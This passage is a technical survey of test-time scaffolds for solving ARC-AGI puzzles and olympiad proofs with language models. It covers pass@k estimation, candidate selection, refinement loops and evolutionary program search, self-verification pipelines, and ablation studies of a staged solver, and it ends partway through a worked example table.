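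### Estimating pass@k

Researchers often want to know how a model would do with k tries without relying on one lucky or unlucky set of k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, generate a larger number of candidates, n, and count the correct ones, c. For each problem, they then calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and average the results over all problems. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is therefore the chance that k candidates picked at random are all wrong.

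With 10 candidates, 2 of them correct, and 2 submitted, there are C(10, 2) = 45 possible pairs. Of these, C(8, 2) = 28 contain only wrong candidates. The estimated chance that at least one submitted candidate is correct is therefore 1 − 28/45 = 17/45, or about 38%.

A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, gives 36% here. It is too low on average because it allows the same candidate to be picked twice. For example, a model that is right half the time has a true pass@2 of 75%. If researchers generate only two candidates, they will find 0, 1 or 2 correct with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The simpler formula gives estimates of 0%, 75% and 100% for these outcomes, with a weighted average of 62.5%. The formula of Chen and colleagues gives 0%, 100% and 100%, with a weighted average of 75%.

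The estimator gives the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen candidates is right. In ARC's official pass@2, the solver chooses its own two answers, so its score can be above or below the 38% in the example, depending on how well it chooses.

### Coverage and selection

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one candidate program is correct, and selection is the choice of which candidates to submit. A system needs both, and it can have high coverage but still select poorly. Chen and colleagues drew 100 programs per problem from Codex-S, an early OpenAI coding model, and at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. When they submitted only the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, they solved 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% for a single sample.

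Varying the candidate programs makes it more likely that at least one is correct. Chen and colleagues adjusted the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. For one of their models, a temperature of 0.2 worked best when sampling one program, and 0.8 worked best when sampling 100. At the higher temperature, each program is less likely to be correct, but the programs differ more from one another.

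Majority voting is the most common way to choose when answers can't be checked. In a version called self-consistency, the model works through the same question several times, and the software submits the most frequent final answer. This works when correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer and mistakes scatter. A correct answer that appears only 30% of the time will win the vote if no wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time. But if one wrong answer appears 40% of the time, more samples only make that answer more likely to win. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that accuracy under voting approaches a fixed limit as the number of samples grows.

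Brown and colleagues measured this gap on 128 competition problems from MATH, using Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, accuracy with voting or a reward model (a second model that scores answers) improved at most from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Greenblatt's system avoided most of this problem by testing the programs before the vote. A correct program that appears five times in 5,000 samples has little chance in a plain vote, but it may well win if it is one of only eight that fit all the demonstration pairs.

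Systems differ in whether coverage or selection limits them more. Land's solver, described in the previous section, failed more test inputs because it never generated a correct candidate than because it chose the wrong one. Moghe and Chin also found that generation was the main limit on their pipeline, as a later section explains.

### Programs that pass the check and fail the test

A program can reproduce every demonstration pair and still give the wrong test grid, like the colour-sorting program in the first section. Lei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Generalization*, measured how often this happens. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote up to 12 programs for each of the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and the software kept the first one that fitted all the pairs. The software found such a program for 52.5% of the puzzles, but the program also solved the test for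 only 31.75% of all 400, so about two in five of the programs it kept were wrong.

Some of these programs contained details that applied only to the demonstration pairs. Others divided the grid into the wrong objects. In one puzzle, the program joined only cells that shared an edge. This made no difference in the demonstration pairs, but in the test input, cells that touch only at a corner must also count as one object.

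Asking o3-mini to write a plan before the code made fitting all the pairs a more reliable sign that a program would solve the test. More than four in five of the programs that fitted also solved it. But the model found fitting programs for fewer puzzles, only 35.5%, so the total number of solved puzzles did not rise.

More sampling does not remove this kind of error. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 programs is correct and 3 in 1,000 are wrong but pass the check. A solver that submits the first program to pass will be right a quarter of the time, whether it can sample ten thousand programs or ten million. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such a ceiling on accuracy in ordinary coding problems. Programs that passed the basic tests failed a more thorough set more often when they came from weaker models. Even with unlimited samples, some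 weak models could not have matched a single try by GPT-4o.

Voting among the programs that pass can raise the maximum accuracy if the wrong ones produce different outputs from one another. A second attempt also helps, as it did with the falling and sorting rules in the first section.

### Did the model or the search solve the puzzles?

Chollet had argued that language models mostly retrieve programs memorised in training and do not create new ones for an unfamiliar task. Greenblatt replied that his result makes it impossible to hold all three of these claims:

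- Solving half of the ARC puzzles requires at least a little learning during the test.
- Choosing among a few thousand programs is not learning in the usual sense.
- Language models never learn during the test.

He rejected the third. "Learning" here means using the demonstration pairs in the prompt, since the weights stay fixed. He defended the second by pointing out that choosing the best of 6,000 random Python programs would fail, so GPT-4o's proposals must already have been close to the right rule.

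Chollet's answer, quoted by a reader under the post, was that generating programs, running them and keeping those that work is program search. On this view, the model provides intuition about where to look, while the search and exact checking do what the model can't do alone. Knoop and Chollet compare the steady gain per doubling to brute force, and note that people consider only a couple of ideas per puzzle. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) estimate in *ARC Prize 2024* that reaching 85% with Greenblatt's method would take about 100 million programs per puzzle and cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles.

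They also report that the entries to the 2020 competition, which searched by brute force without a language model, together solved 49% of the private set. This weakens Greenblatt's first claim, because it shows that a solver can reach about half without much learning during the test. But brute-force solvers search small languages of ready-made grid operations. GPT-4o wrote ordinary Python, where a blind search would be hopeless, so the model clearly contributed a great deal. It is less clear how much it learned from the demonstration pairs rather than relying on common grid transformations it already knew. Greenblatt could have tested this by having GPT-4o write the same number of programs without seeing the pairs, but he doesn't report doing so.

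Mitchell doubts that a solver that needs thousands of programs and a long hand-made prompt is doing the kind of abstraction ARC was meant to test. She compares the system to a chess computer, which examines far more moves than a strong human player, who understands the position and needs less search. Other critics gave Greenblatt himself much of the credit. He replied that he spent most of his effort on worked examples and on making up for GPT-4o's poor vision, and that people who rely on schooling and software still do their own thinking.

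Later models needed far less scaffolding. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a version of o3 trained on some public ARC puzzles scored 75.7% on the semi-private set with six samples per puzzle, averaging about 56,000 tokens each. ARC Prize speculated that o3 was searching through possible chains of reasoning.

One reader of Greenblatt's post had proposed a test for the claim that a language model needs a separate program to do part of the work. The claim would be false if a model could score highly by reading the puzzles and returning the answers directly. Current models do this on ARC-AGI-1, normally without being able to run code. These puzzles therefore no longer require an outside search, but a model can still propose and reject many rules in a long chain of reasoning before it settles on an answer.

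## Revising candidate answers with feedback

Greenblatt's system sent its most promising failed programs back to GPT-4o for one round of revision, which raised the system's score by 13 points. A refinement loop repeats this step. Chollet and colleagues define it as "a per-task iterative program optimization loop guided by a feedback signal". The scaffold tests a candidate answer, reports the faults to the model, and then tests the model's revised answer.

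### The loop as an algorithm

The ARC systems in this section are mostly variations on one procedure:

```
ask the model for N rules that might explain the demonstration pairs
repeat up to G times:
    for each new rule:
        apply it to every demonstration input
        score it by pairs exactly right, then by cells right
    stop if enough rules get every pair right
    choose the best-scoring rules as parents
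    for each parent, or each small group of parents:
        show the model the rule, its outputs and the wrong cells
        ask for a corrected rule, or one that combines the group
apply the best rules to the test input
submit the first two different grids
```

Suppose that the first candidate for the invented puzzle in the first section moves the whole picture down one row. It gets pair A right, but three of the nine cells in pair B are wrong. The feedback could mark each of them with the candidate's value and then the correct one:

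```
0       0       0
0       3→0     0
0→5     0→3     0
```

The marks show that the 5 should have stayed on the bottom row and the 3 should have fallen further, which comes close to stating the right rule. If the model instead samples a new answer without seeing the marks, it may well propose the same faulty rule again.

Unlike independent sampling, revision builds each new candidate on an old one, so the model can waste many calls patching a wrong idea. Scoring candidates by the share of cells they get right can make this worse. In a puzzle that changes only a few cells, a program that returns the input unchanged might score 90%, while a program with the right idea and a small positioning error scores 60%. For this reason, most scaffolds keep several candidates at a time.

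### Evolving Python programs

Jeremy Berman's first system held the top score on the ARC-AGI-Pub leaderboard in December 2024. The model was Claude Sonnet 3.5, from Anthropic. As Berman explains in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (2024), the model writes Python programs, and the software ranks them first by the number of demonstration pairs they reproduce exactly and then by the number of correct cells. The best programs become parents of the next generation:

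| Step | Parents | New programs |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | None | 50, then 200 more if needed |
| Second generation, single parents | 10 best | 100 |
| Third generation, single parents | 5 best | 25 |
| Fourth generation, single parents | 5 best | 25 |
| Second generation, pooled parents | 5 groups | 25 |
| Third generation, pooled parents | 5 groups | 25 |

This adds up to 450 programs from 31 different prompts, slightly below Berman's stated maximum of 500. The system runs the first 50 programs on their own because they are enough for many easy puzzles, and it can then skip the other 200 calls.

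Pooling means putting several parents into one prompt. Berman gives the example of a puzzle with three demonstration pairs, where 30 programs solve the first two pairs and only one solves the third. Keeping just the ten best programs would discard that one, even though it contains the idea the others lack. A pooled prompt includes programs that do well on each pair, with an instruction to combine them. But pooled prompts are long, so they cost more, and Berman found that models attend less closely to long prompts. The final system therefore ran single-parent and pooled revision side by side.

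Berman's system scored 53.6% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 with two attempts per puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the run's cost at $2,900, or about $29 a puzzle. Greenblatt's system had scored 43% on the same set with more than 2,000 programs per puzzle. It used GPT-4o, so part of the improvement may come from Berman's use of a better model.

Berman ran a smaller experiment that kept the model and the number of calls fixed, comparing 200 independent programs with four generations of 50 on 60 public training puzzles. The independent programs solved 42 puzzles and the four generations solved 45, a difference that could easily be chance. Of those 45 solutions, 26 came from the first generation, before any revision, and 19 came later. If the first 50 independent programs also solved about 26, the other 150 solved about 16, three fewer than the 150 revisions. Greenblatt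 found a much larger advantage for revision, but on harder puzzles and after thousands of samples, when new attempts had almost stopped helping.

### Evolving English instructions

In September 2025, Berman replaced the Python programs with instructions in plain English. The new system, which Berman describes in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* (2025), used Grok 4, a reasoning model from xAI. It works in three steps:

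1. Grok 4 writes 30 candidate instructions.
2. If none of them gets every demonstration pair right, Grok 4 revises each of the five best separately, after seeing its outputs and a map of the wrong cells.
3. If there is still no perfect instruction, Grok 4 sees the five best together and writes five new ones.

The maximum is therefore 40 instructions, compared with about 450 programs in the earlier system. Longer loops were hard to run because Grok 4 reasons at length. On many puzzles, a prompt with more than two instructions exceeded the token limit and the reply stalled.

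Berman made the change because many ARC-AGI-2 rules are awkward to write as code. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) discusses, for example, a puzzle in which a red line divides the grid in all three demonstration pairs, with a pattern to its left. In one test input the line is yellow and doesn't reach the full height, and in another it is green with the pattern on its right. An English instruction can refer to "the dividing line", and the model following it will probably recognise the line in each case. Code needs an exact definition of the line, and a program that looks for a full column of red cells will fit the demonstration pairs but fail the test.

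Software can no longer run the rule, however, so the scaffold scores an instruction by calling Grok 4 again for each demonstration pair and asking it to apply the instruction to the input. With three pairs, testing 40 instructions takes 120 extra calls to a slow and expensive model. The score also becomes noisy because it depends on how Grok 4 applies the instruction, whereas a Python program gives the same output every time. If Grok 4 carries out a correct instruction without a slip 90% of the time, the instruction passes all three pairs in only 73% of cases (0.9³). In the other 27%, the loop may try to repair a rule that was already right. A vague instruction may also pass because a capable model guesses what it was supposed to mean.

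English instructions also require a model that can follow them accurately. Trelis states in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that the method was not possible with models weaker than Grok 4.

### A library of earlier programs

Eric Pang's system, also from September 2025, used Grok 4 too but wrote programs only in Python. It stores these programs in a library and reuses them in later puzzles. Most refinement loops carry nothing over from one puzzle to the next, so a model that works out how to make cells fall in one puzzle has to work it out again in another.

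Pang first ran the system on 1,000 public training puzzles, requesting one program per puzzle. Some calls timed out or returned invalid code, which left a library of 538 programs. For each new puzzle, the software runs every stored program on the demonstration pairs and picks two at random, favouring those with better scores. It then shows Grok 4 these two programs, with the differences between their outputs and the correct grids, and asks for a better one. The best new program joins the library, even if it is not perfect. In the official test, the system requested only ten programs per puzzle, five in each of two passes.

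Because Berman and Pang used the same model on the same semi-private sets, their scores are fairly easy to compare:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 alone | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Pang, Python with a library | 77.1% at $2.56 a puzzle | 26.0% at $3.97 a puzzle |
| Berman, English instructions | 79.6% at $8.42 a puzzle | 29.4% at $30.40 a puzzle |

The ARC-AGI-2 costs are ARC Prize's totals for the two runs, $476 for Pang's and $3,648 for Berman's, divided by the 120 puzzles. Berman's system solved about four more ARC-AGI-2 puzzles than Pang's and cost nearly eight times as much. This small lead is weak evidence that English works better than Python. It is also hard to attribute Pang's low cost to the library alone, since the system made few model calls and tested its programs without calling a model. Rerunning the system with an empty library would be a fair test of the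 library's effect.

### The 2026 systems on ARC-AGI-2

Imbue, an AI company, published a more elaborate loop in February 2026, which it calls the Darwinian Evolver. It starts with a program that returns the input grid unchanged and improves it for at most 16 rounds, stopping early once two programs score high enough. Imbue used the same prompts for three models and reports these scores on the public evaluation set, with two attempts per puzzle:

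| Model | Alone | With the system | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | $2.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | $2.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | $8.71 |

Imbue emphasises that the weakest model, Kimi K2.5, nearly tripled its score. But the system removed a larger share of failures for the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro (59%), than for Gemini 3 Flash (42%) or Kimi K2.5 (25%). Imbue also submitted the system for the semi-private test, but ARC Prize was not evaluating new community entries at the time.

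The scoring is designed to favour programs that will also work on the test inputs. Correctness on the demonstration pairs makes up 90% of a program's score, a reasoning model's assessment of how well the program suits the test inputs makes up 7%, and the simplicity of the code makes up 3%. Looking at the test inputs is legitimate because every solver receives them.

Imbue assigns a correctness score of 0.2 to a program that copies the input and 0.9 to one that gets every cell right, plus a bonus of 0.1 for a perfect grid. Suppose copying the input gets 70% of the cells right and a candidate gets 91%. If the scale between the two fixed points is linear, the candidate receives 0.2 + 0.7 × (0.91 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.69. Using the copied input as a baseline stops a program from earning a high score merely because most of the grid never changes.

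Simplicity is a less reliable guide. In the invented puzzle, the wrong rule (sorting each column) takes less code than the right one (letting cells fall), so it would score better on simplicity. Only the reasoning model's assessment could outweigh that.

Imbue's *LLM-based Evolution as a Universal Optimizer* (2026) explains how the system chooses parent programs. The system passes each program's score through an S-shaped function that exaggerates differences around a midpoint, which rises as the population improves. With the usual form of this function, a sharpness of 10 and a midpoint of 0.7, a program scoring 0.9 gets a weight of 0.88 and one scoring 0.5 gets 0.12, so weak programs always keep some chance of selection. A program's weight then shrinks as it has more children, which keeps the search from concentrating on one program that looks promising but leads nowhere.

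A quarter of the time, the model gets three parents to combine. Otherwise it revises one parent and is told at random to make either a small correction or a completely new interpretation. The software discards a child that produces the same grids as its parent on all inputs. Imbue also tried evolving English rules without code, as Berman had done, but this cost much more and brought no significant gain. Imbue's method still has the model describe the rule in English before writing the program.

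Confluence Labs, a start-up, reports a higher score on the same public set, 97.9% at $11.77 a puzzle. Its system also has models write programs, lets them build on their earlier work over a long session and gives them a precise way to measure progress. But the company's announcement omits the base model's name and its score without the system, so readers cannot tell how much the scaffold added. The lead over Imbue is about three puzzles out of 120. GPT-6.2 has since scored 95.8% on the semi-private set without such a scaffold.

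Neither company compares its loop with independent sampling at the same cost. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) makes this comparison for ShinkaEvolve, one of the systems that inspired Imbue's. Each method had a budget of $20, and the tasks were nine problems in which programs search for better mathematical bounds. Independent sampling was competitive with ShinkaEvolve, and a simple sequential method, in which new samples take earlier ones into account, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on most problems. The result may not hold for ARC, but it suggests that a few rounds of simple feedback could provide much of the benefit without elaborate rules for choosing parents.

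### Mathematical proofs without an exact check

ARC Prize (2025) points out that a scaffold can build a general refinement loop only where it has a source of feedback. A proof in ordinary language has no demonstration pairs to test it on. Software can completely check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, but these proofs are long and hard to read. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had the model check its own proofs instead. They tested this on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students.

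The same model plays every role, without web search or code:

1. It writes a proof, following a prompt that demands rigour and forbids guessing.
2. It reviews the proof and improves it.
3. In a separate call, it acts as a verifier and lists the faults it finds, but must not fix them.
4. It can go through the list and delete complaints that are mistaken.
5. It corrects the proof, which then returns to step 3.

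The verifier must sort faults into two kinds. A critical error, such as a false calculation, breaks the argument, and the verifier skips whatever depends on it. A justification gap is a step that may be true but is not sufficiently justified, so the verifier assumes it is true and continues. The system accepts a proof only if it passes five checks, and gives up if serious faults keep appearing.

Requiring five passes makes a bad proof less likely to be accepted. If the verifier misses a particular error 30% of the time and the checks are independent, the error gets past all five only 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). But the same model makes every check, so it may miss the same error each time. The rule also makes a correct proof less likely to pass. If the verifier wrongly objects to a correct proof in 10% of checks, the proof passes all five only 59% of the time. Huang and Yang did not measure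 either rate. From experience, they judged that the verifier seldom misses critical errors and sometimes objects to steps that mathematicians would consider trivial.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, and failed the sixth with all three. Huang and Yang report this as about 85.7%, although five out of six is 83.3%. The higher figure equals 36 of the contest's 42 points, so it may include one point for partial work on the sixth problem. On that problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro found an easy upper bound, then gave an invalid proof that nothing smaller was possible, using a false claim about where the tiles could lie.

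For comparison, Huang and Yang cite MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions. Each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose its best one for human grading. GPT-5 scored highest, at 38.1%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 31.6% and Grok 4 at 21.4%. This is a better baseline than a single attempt, but Huang and Yang don't specify how many times they ran the pipeline on each problem, so it may have used far more computation than the baseline. They published their proofs but report no independent grading of them. In the first version of the work, two of the five solutions depended on hints, such as a suggestion to try induction. The pipeline later solved both problems without hints, using more computation.

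The result from a university contest is more convincing. MathArena itself ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, which took place after the code's release. The code scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone. These scores would have ranked third and 92nd among the 434 human participants. The two conditions used very different amounts of computation, but here the gain can't come from hints, generous self-grading or tuning on the test problems.

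### Can a model correct itself?

The Olympiad results seem to contradict a well-known finding from 2023. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. Without outside feedback, accuracy fell. Earlier researchers had reported gains because their software used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the answer was right. The table shows both versions, with up to two rounds of correction:

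| Model and test | First answer | No outside feedback | Stopped by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

When the answer key decides whether a model should revise, the model can never replace a right answer with a wrong one. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, two different random guesses after a wrong first answer would find the right one half the time. That alone would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with the answer key.

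Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its original answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K questions. When it changed an answer, it more often made a correct answer wrong than a wrong answer correct. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" describes two other ways in which studies had overstated self-correction. Some studies compared methods without matching the number of responses. When several copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers to GSM8K questions, accuracy reached 83.0% with nine responses, but a majority vote over nine responses reached 88.2%. Other studies put useful instructions only in the request for feedback. On a writing task with required words, a first prompt with clearer instructions scored 81.8% with one call, and self-correction then lowered this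 to 75.1%.

None of this counts against the ARC systems, because the demonstration pairs provide outside feedback without revealing the test answer. The pairs also show where a candidate went wrong. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) found that models that could not find a mistake could often fix it once they were told where it was. A map of wrong cells provides this kind of help, although it locates the error in the output, not in the reasoning.

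The Olympiad pipeline is an exception because it succeeds without outside feedback. Several differences could explain this. Its models had much more training in reasoning than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A proof also shows every step, so a verifier can look for a specific fault instead of judging whether a final number seems right. Some of the gain may come from extra room to reason rather than from correction. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens in one call and almost always ran out while writing the first proof, so the second call gave it room to finish. Huang and Yang don't report scores with the verifier or the second call removed, so their results can't separate these explanations.

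*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) compares self-correction on different kinds of task, including those with explicit constraints that a model can check and those where a second pass allows more careful reasoning.

Maheswaran, Lakhani and colleagues (2026), in *Squeeze Evolve*, studied loops that combine answers without any outside check. A model writes many candidate answers, then repeatedly reads small groups of them and writes a new answer from each group. This often increases the share of correct candidates, but it rarely produces a correct answer when none of the candidates in the group is correct. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Qwen3 models never recovered the right answer from four wrong candidates and always kept it when all four were right. When a single model ran the loop on GPQA Diamond, its candidates became more alike with each round, and the share of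 questions with at least one correct candidate fell.

The first answers matter most. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was 88% when a Qwen3 model trained to reason wrote them and a weaker one combined them, but 65% when the roles were reversed. Squeeze Evolve therefore uses its strongest model at the start and gives much of the later work to a cheaper one, which also keeps the candidates more varied.

The system decides which groups need the stronger model by estimating confidence from the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. At each position, it averages the logarithms of these probabilities and reverses the sign. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.3, while two tokens at 0.5 each give 0.7. A higher number means one token was much more likely than the others. Groups that contained a correct answer had higher average confidence, so the measure can partly replace an outside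 check, although a model can also be confident and wrong.

Maheswaran and colleagues report that Squeeze Evolve scored 97.5% on the public ARC-AGI-2 set at $7.74 a puzzle, without running any code. Confluence Labs, whose system tests programs, scored about the same, so by 2026 exact testing was no longer necessary for a top score on these puzzles. But Squeeze Evolve combines several models, so the result doesn't show that any one of them could have corrected its own mistakes.

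## Dividing the work into stages and measuring each one

Most of the scaffolds described so far differ in several ways, often including the model, so their scores don't show which part was responsible for the results. To separate the effects of the parts, Moghe and Chin built four versions of a solver, each more elaborate than the last. All four used DeepSeek V3.2 with thinking mode off, the same 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the same text format for the grids and the same scoring code.

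### Four versions of one solver

The simplest version uses one call to get the output grid. The second also uses one call, but the reply must contain a "reasoning" field before the grid field, so the model has to analyse the puzzle first.

The third version, the Explorer-Definer Pipeline, searches for patterns and writes a program in separate calls. The fourth, the Reflective Orchestrator, lets the program-writing stage trigger another search when its rule isn't working.

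| Version | Attempts | Score | 95% interval | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | 15.50% | 12.00 to 19.25 | $0.002 |
| One call, enforced reasoning | 1 | 30.00% | 25.50 to 34.50 | $0.004 |
| Pipeline | 1 | 54.75% | 49.75 to 59.50 | $0.25 |
| Pipeline | 2 | 57.50% | 52.75 to 62.50 | $0.25 |
| Orchestrator | 2 | 67.25% | 62.75 to 71.75 | $0.62 |

The second attempt was worth only 2.75 points to the pipeline, so the difference in the number of attempts matters little here.

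To measure the uncertainty of each step, Moghe and Chin drew 400 puzzles at random from the set of 400, allowing repeats, and calculated the difference between two versions' scores on those puzzles. They did this 10,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the differences. Both versions face the same puzzles in every draw, so an unusually hard draw lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference.

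| Step | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One call to enforced reasoning, one attempt each | 14.50 | 9.75 to 19.25 |
| Enforced reasoning to pipeline, one attempt each | 24.75 | 20.00 to 29.50 |
| Pipeline to orchestrator, two attempts each | 9.75 | 6.50 to 13.25 |
| One call (one attempt) to orchestrator (two) | 51.75 | 46.50 to 57.00 |

Each version ran only once, so these intervals don't cover differences between repeated runs. From informal comparisons, Moghe and Chin estimate these differences at about 2 points in either direction, which is too small to explain any of the steps.

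The costs are low largely because DeepSeek's prices are low. At $0.30 per million prompt tokens and $0.38 per million output tokens, $0.25 buys roughly 660,000 to 830,000 tokens, and the orchestrator's $0.62 buys 1.6 to 2.1 million. The same scaffold could cost many times as much with a more expensive model.

### How the pipeline works

A puzzle goes through the pipeline in five steps:

1. Five "explorers", which are separate runs of the model, study the demonstration pairs. Each can use about 100,000 tokens. It has one tool for private thoughts and another for recording patterns, and its instructions list things to check, such as symmetry, movement, objects and counts.
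2. Each explorer condenses its findings into about 4,000 tokens. The summary gives a likely rule, a rough procedure, some observations and a level of confidence.
3. Five "definers" each read the demonstration pairs and all five summaries, then write a Python program for the rule.
4. The scaffold runs each program on the demonstration inputs. If a program gets at least half of the pairs right but not all, the definer sees what went wrong and may revise the program once.
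5. The scaffold ranks the programs by how many pairs they reproduce, merges those that give the same test grid, and submits the top two grids that remain.

The summaries shorten the second stage's input. Five explorers can produce half a million tokens in total, but a definer reads only about 20,000 tokens of notes. Those notes include the explorers' disagreements, because the scaffold doesn't select a single summary.

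Merging identical grids stops the scaffold from using both attempts on the same answer. Without merging, this could easily happen, because several definers often arrive at the same wrong rule and write it as different programs.

### What each part of the pipeline added

Moghe and Chin tried 45 settings of the pipeline, varying the number of explorers, their temperature and the number of definers. The number of explorers mattered most. The best score rose from 45.50% with one explorer to 52.75% with two and 57.50% with five. Additional definers helped less. With five explorers, the fourth and fifth definers each added under a point. An explorer temperature of 0.5 did slightly better than 0 or 1, presumably because it gave the explorers some variety without making each one much worse.

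They also removed two features from the full pipeline:

| Version of the pipeline | Score, two attempts | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 57.50% | | |
| Without the definers' scratchpad | 51.75% | −5.75 | −9.00 to −2.50 |
| Without revision | 56.75% | −0.75 | −2.00 to +0.25 |

Removing the scratchpad, the tool for private thoughts, also cut the cost by 32%, to $0.17 a puzzle, so the definers were writing much less. The loss may therefore come from having fewer tokens to reason with rather than from lacking a separate place to put them.

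Revision changed the score by only three puzzles, which could be chance. Greenblatt's system gained far more from revision, but it could pick the most promising failures from thousands of programs. The pipeline has five programs per puzzle and revises each at most once, and only if it already gets half of the pairs right. This result covers only one brief round of revision and doesn't show that longer refinement loops are useless.

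The largest gain, from enforced reasoning to the pipeline, is harder to attribute to a single change because the pipeline makes many more calls, writes a program where the single-call versions write a grid, and tests that program before submitting an answer. With only one explorer, the pipeline reached 45.50%, so more than half of its gain over enforced reasoning doesn't depend on having several explorers.

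Moghe and Chin did not test a pipeline that writes grids directly or compare their pipeline with plain sampling at the same cost. The $0.25 spent on one puzzle would pay for about 60 single calls with enforced reasoning. If each call wrote a program and the scaffold kept those that fitted every pair, the result might be well above 30%. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 24.75 points comes from dividing the work into stages.

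### Is generation or selection the limit?

After the test, Moghe and Chin checked all five programs for each puzzle against the true answer to find out whether the pipeline usually failed because it had no correct program or because it chose the wrong one.

On average, 46.40% of the programs were correct, which is the pass@1 estimate from an earlier section. Submitting the two best-ranked grids solved 57.50% of the puzzles. This was about 95% of what a perfect selector could have achieved with the same programs, so better selection could have raised the score only to about 60.5%, a gain of about 3 points, or 12 puzzles. For most puzzles, either most of the programs were correct or none were.

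Moghe and Chin concluded that candidate generation was limiting the score. They predicted that a scaffold that could produce different kinds of candidates would score higher, even with the same selection method.

The definers' temperature setting may have exaggerated the pattern. All five read the same notes and ran at temperature 0, at which a model always picks its most likely next token, so any differences between them came from small irregularities in how the provider's computers ran the model. Five near-copies will tend to succeed or fail together, and adding a sixth won't help much. A higher temperature would have been an easy way to get more varied programs, but the experiment used only 0.

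### Asking for a new search

A definer can detect that its program fails, but it has only the original notes to work from. If all five explorers missed the right idea, the definer can only patch a wrong one. Moghe and Chin found transcripts in which a definer correctly identified what was failing and then added increasingly elaborate fixes.

The orchestrator gives the definer a tool that starts two new explorers and sends them a message written by the definer. The definer's instructions tell it to fill this message mainly with ideas that have already failed. Without this guidance, a new search might well repeat the first one. The new explorers' notes go into the definer's context, and the definer can then revise its program or write a different one.

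Each definer gets at most 15 rounds and three requests for new explorers. It stops as soon as a program reproduces every demonstration pair, but it can also stop without finding one. The scaffold stops it after five failed program runs in a row. The method for choosing the two answers is the same as in the pipeline.

As predicted, the share of correct programs rose, from 46.40% to 56.21%. This 9.81-point gain is almost the same as the 9.75-point gain in the final score. Moghe and Chin argue that if the orchestrator had only made selection easier, the final score would have risen by more than the share of correct programs. The maximum of 60.5% is a more direct argument, because even a perfect selector could not have reached 67.25% with the pipeline's programs.

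Whether the new explorers caused the gain is less certain, because the orchestrator also allows many more rounds of revision than the pipeline and costs about two and a half times as much. Moghe and Chin say the cleanest test would be to run the orchestrator with the new tool switched off, but they did not do this because of the cost.

They looked instead at which definers had used the tool. The orchestrator solved 45 puzzles that the pipeline failed. Since its total was only 39 higher, it must have failed six that the pipeline solved. In 31 of the 45, the definer that found the answer had asked for new explorers, and the other 14 were solved without any request. This suggests that the tool helped, but a definer is more likely to ask when a puzzle is difficult, and further revision alone might have solved some of the 31.

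The number of explorers is another possible explanation. Five definers with three requests each can start up to 30 new explorers, bringing the total to 35. Going from two explorers to five had helped the pipeline, but nobody tested the pipeline with 35.

Many of the requests for new explorers achieved nothing. About a quarter of the definers made an average of 2.2 requests each and still used all 15 rounds without reproducing a single demonstration pair. These runs were the main reason the orchestrator cost more.

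### A puzzle with two rules that fit

Moghe and Chin describe puzzle 3a301edc in detail. Each input shows a coloured shape inside a larger region of another colour. The output adds a border around this region in the inner shape's colour. The difficulty is working out how thick the border should be.

One rule sets the border's thickness from the size of the inner shape. If the shape is square, the border is as thick as the square's side. If it is an oblong, the border is one cell thinner than the shorter side.

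The other rule sets the border width to whichever is larger, the gap between the inner shape and the edge of the larger region or the difference between the digits that stand for the two colours. A single-cell shape, however, always gets a border of 1.

| Pair | Inner shape | Shape rule | Arithmetic rule | Correct thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 by 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 | max(2, 1) = 2 | 2 |
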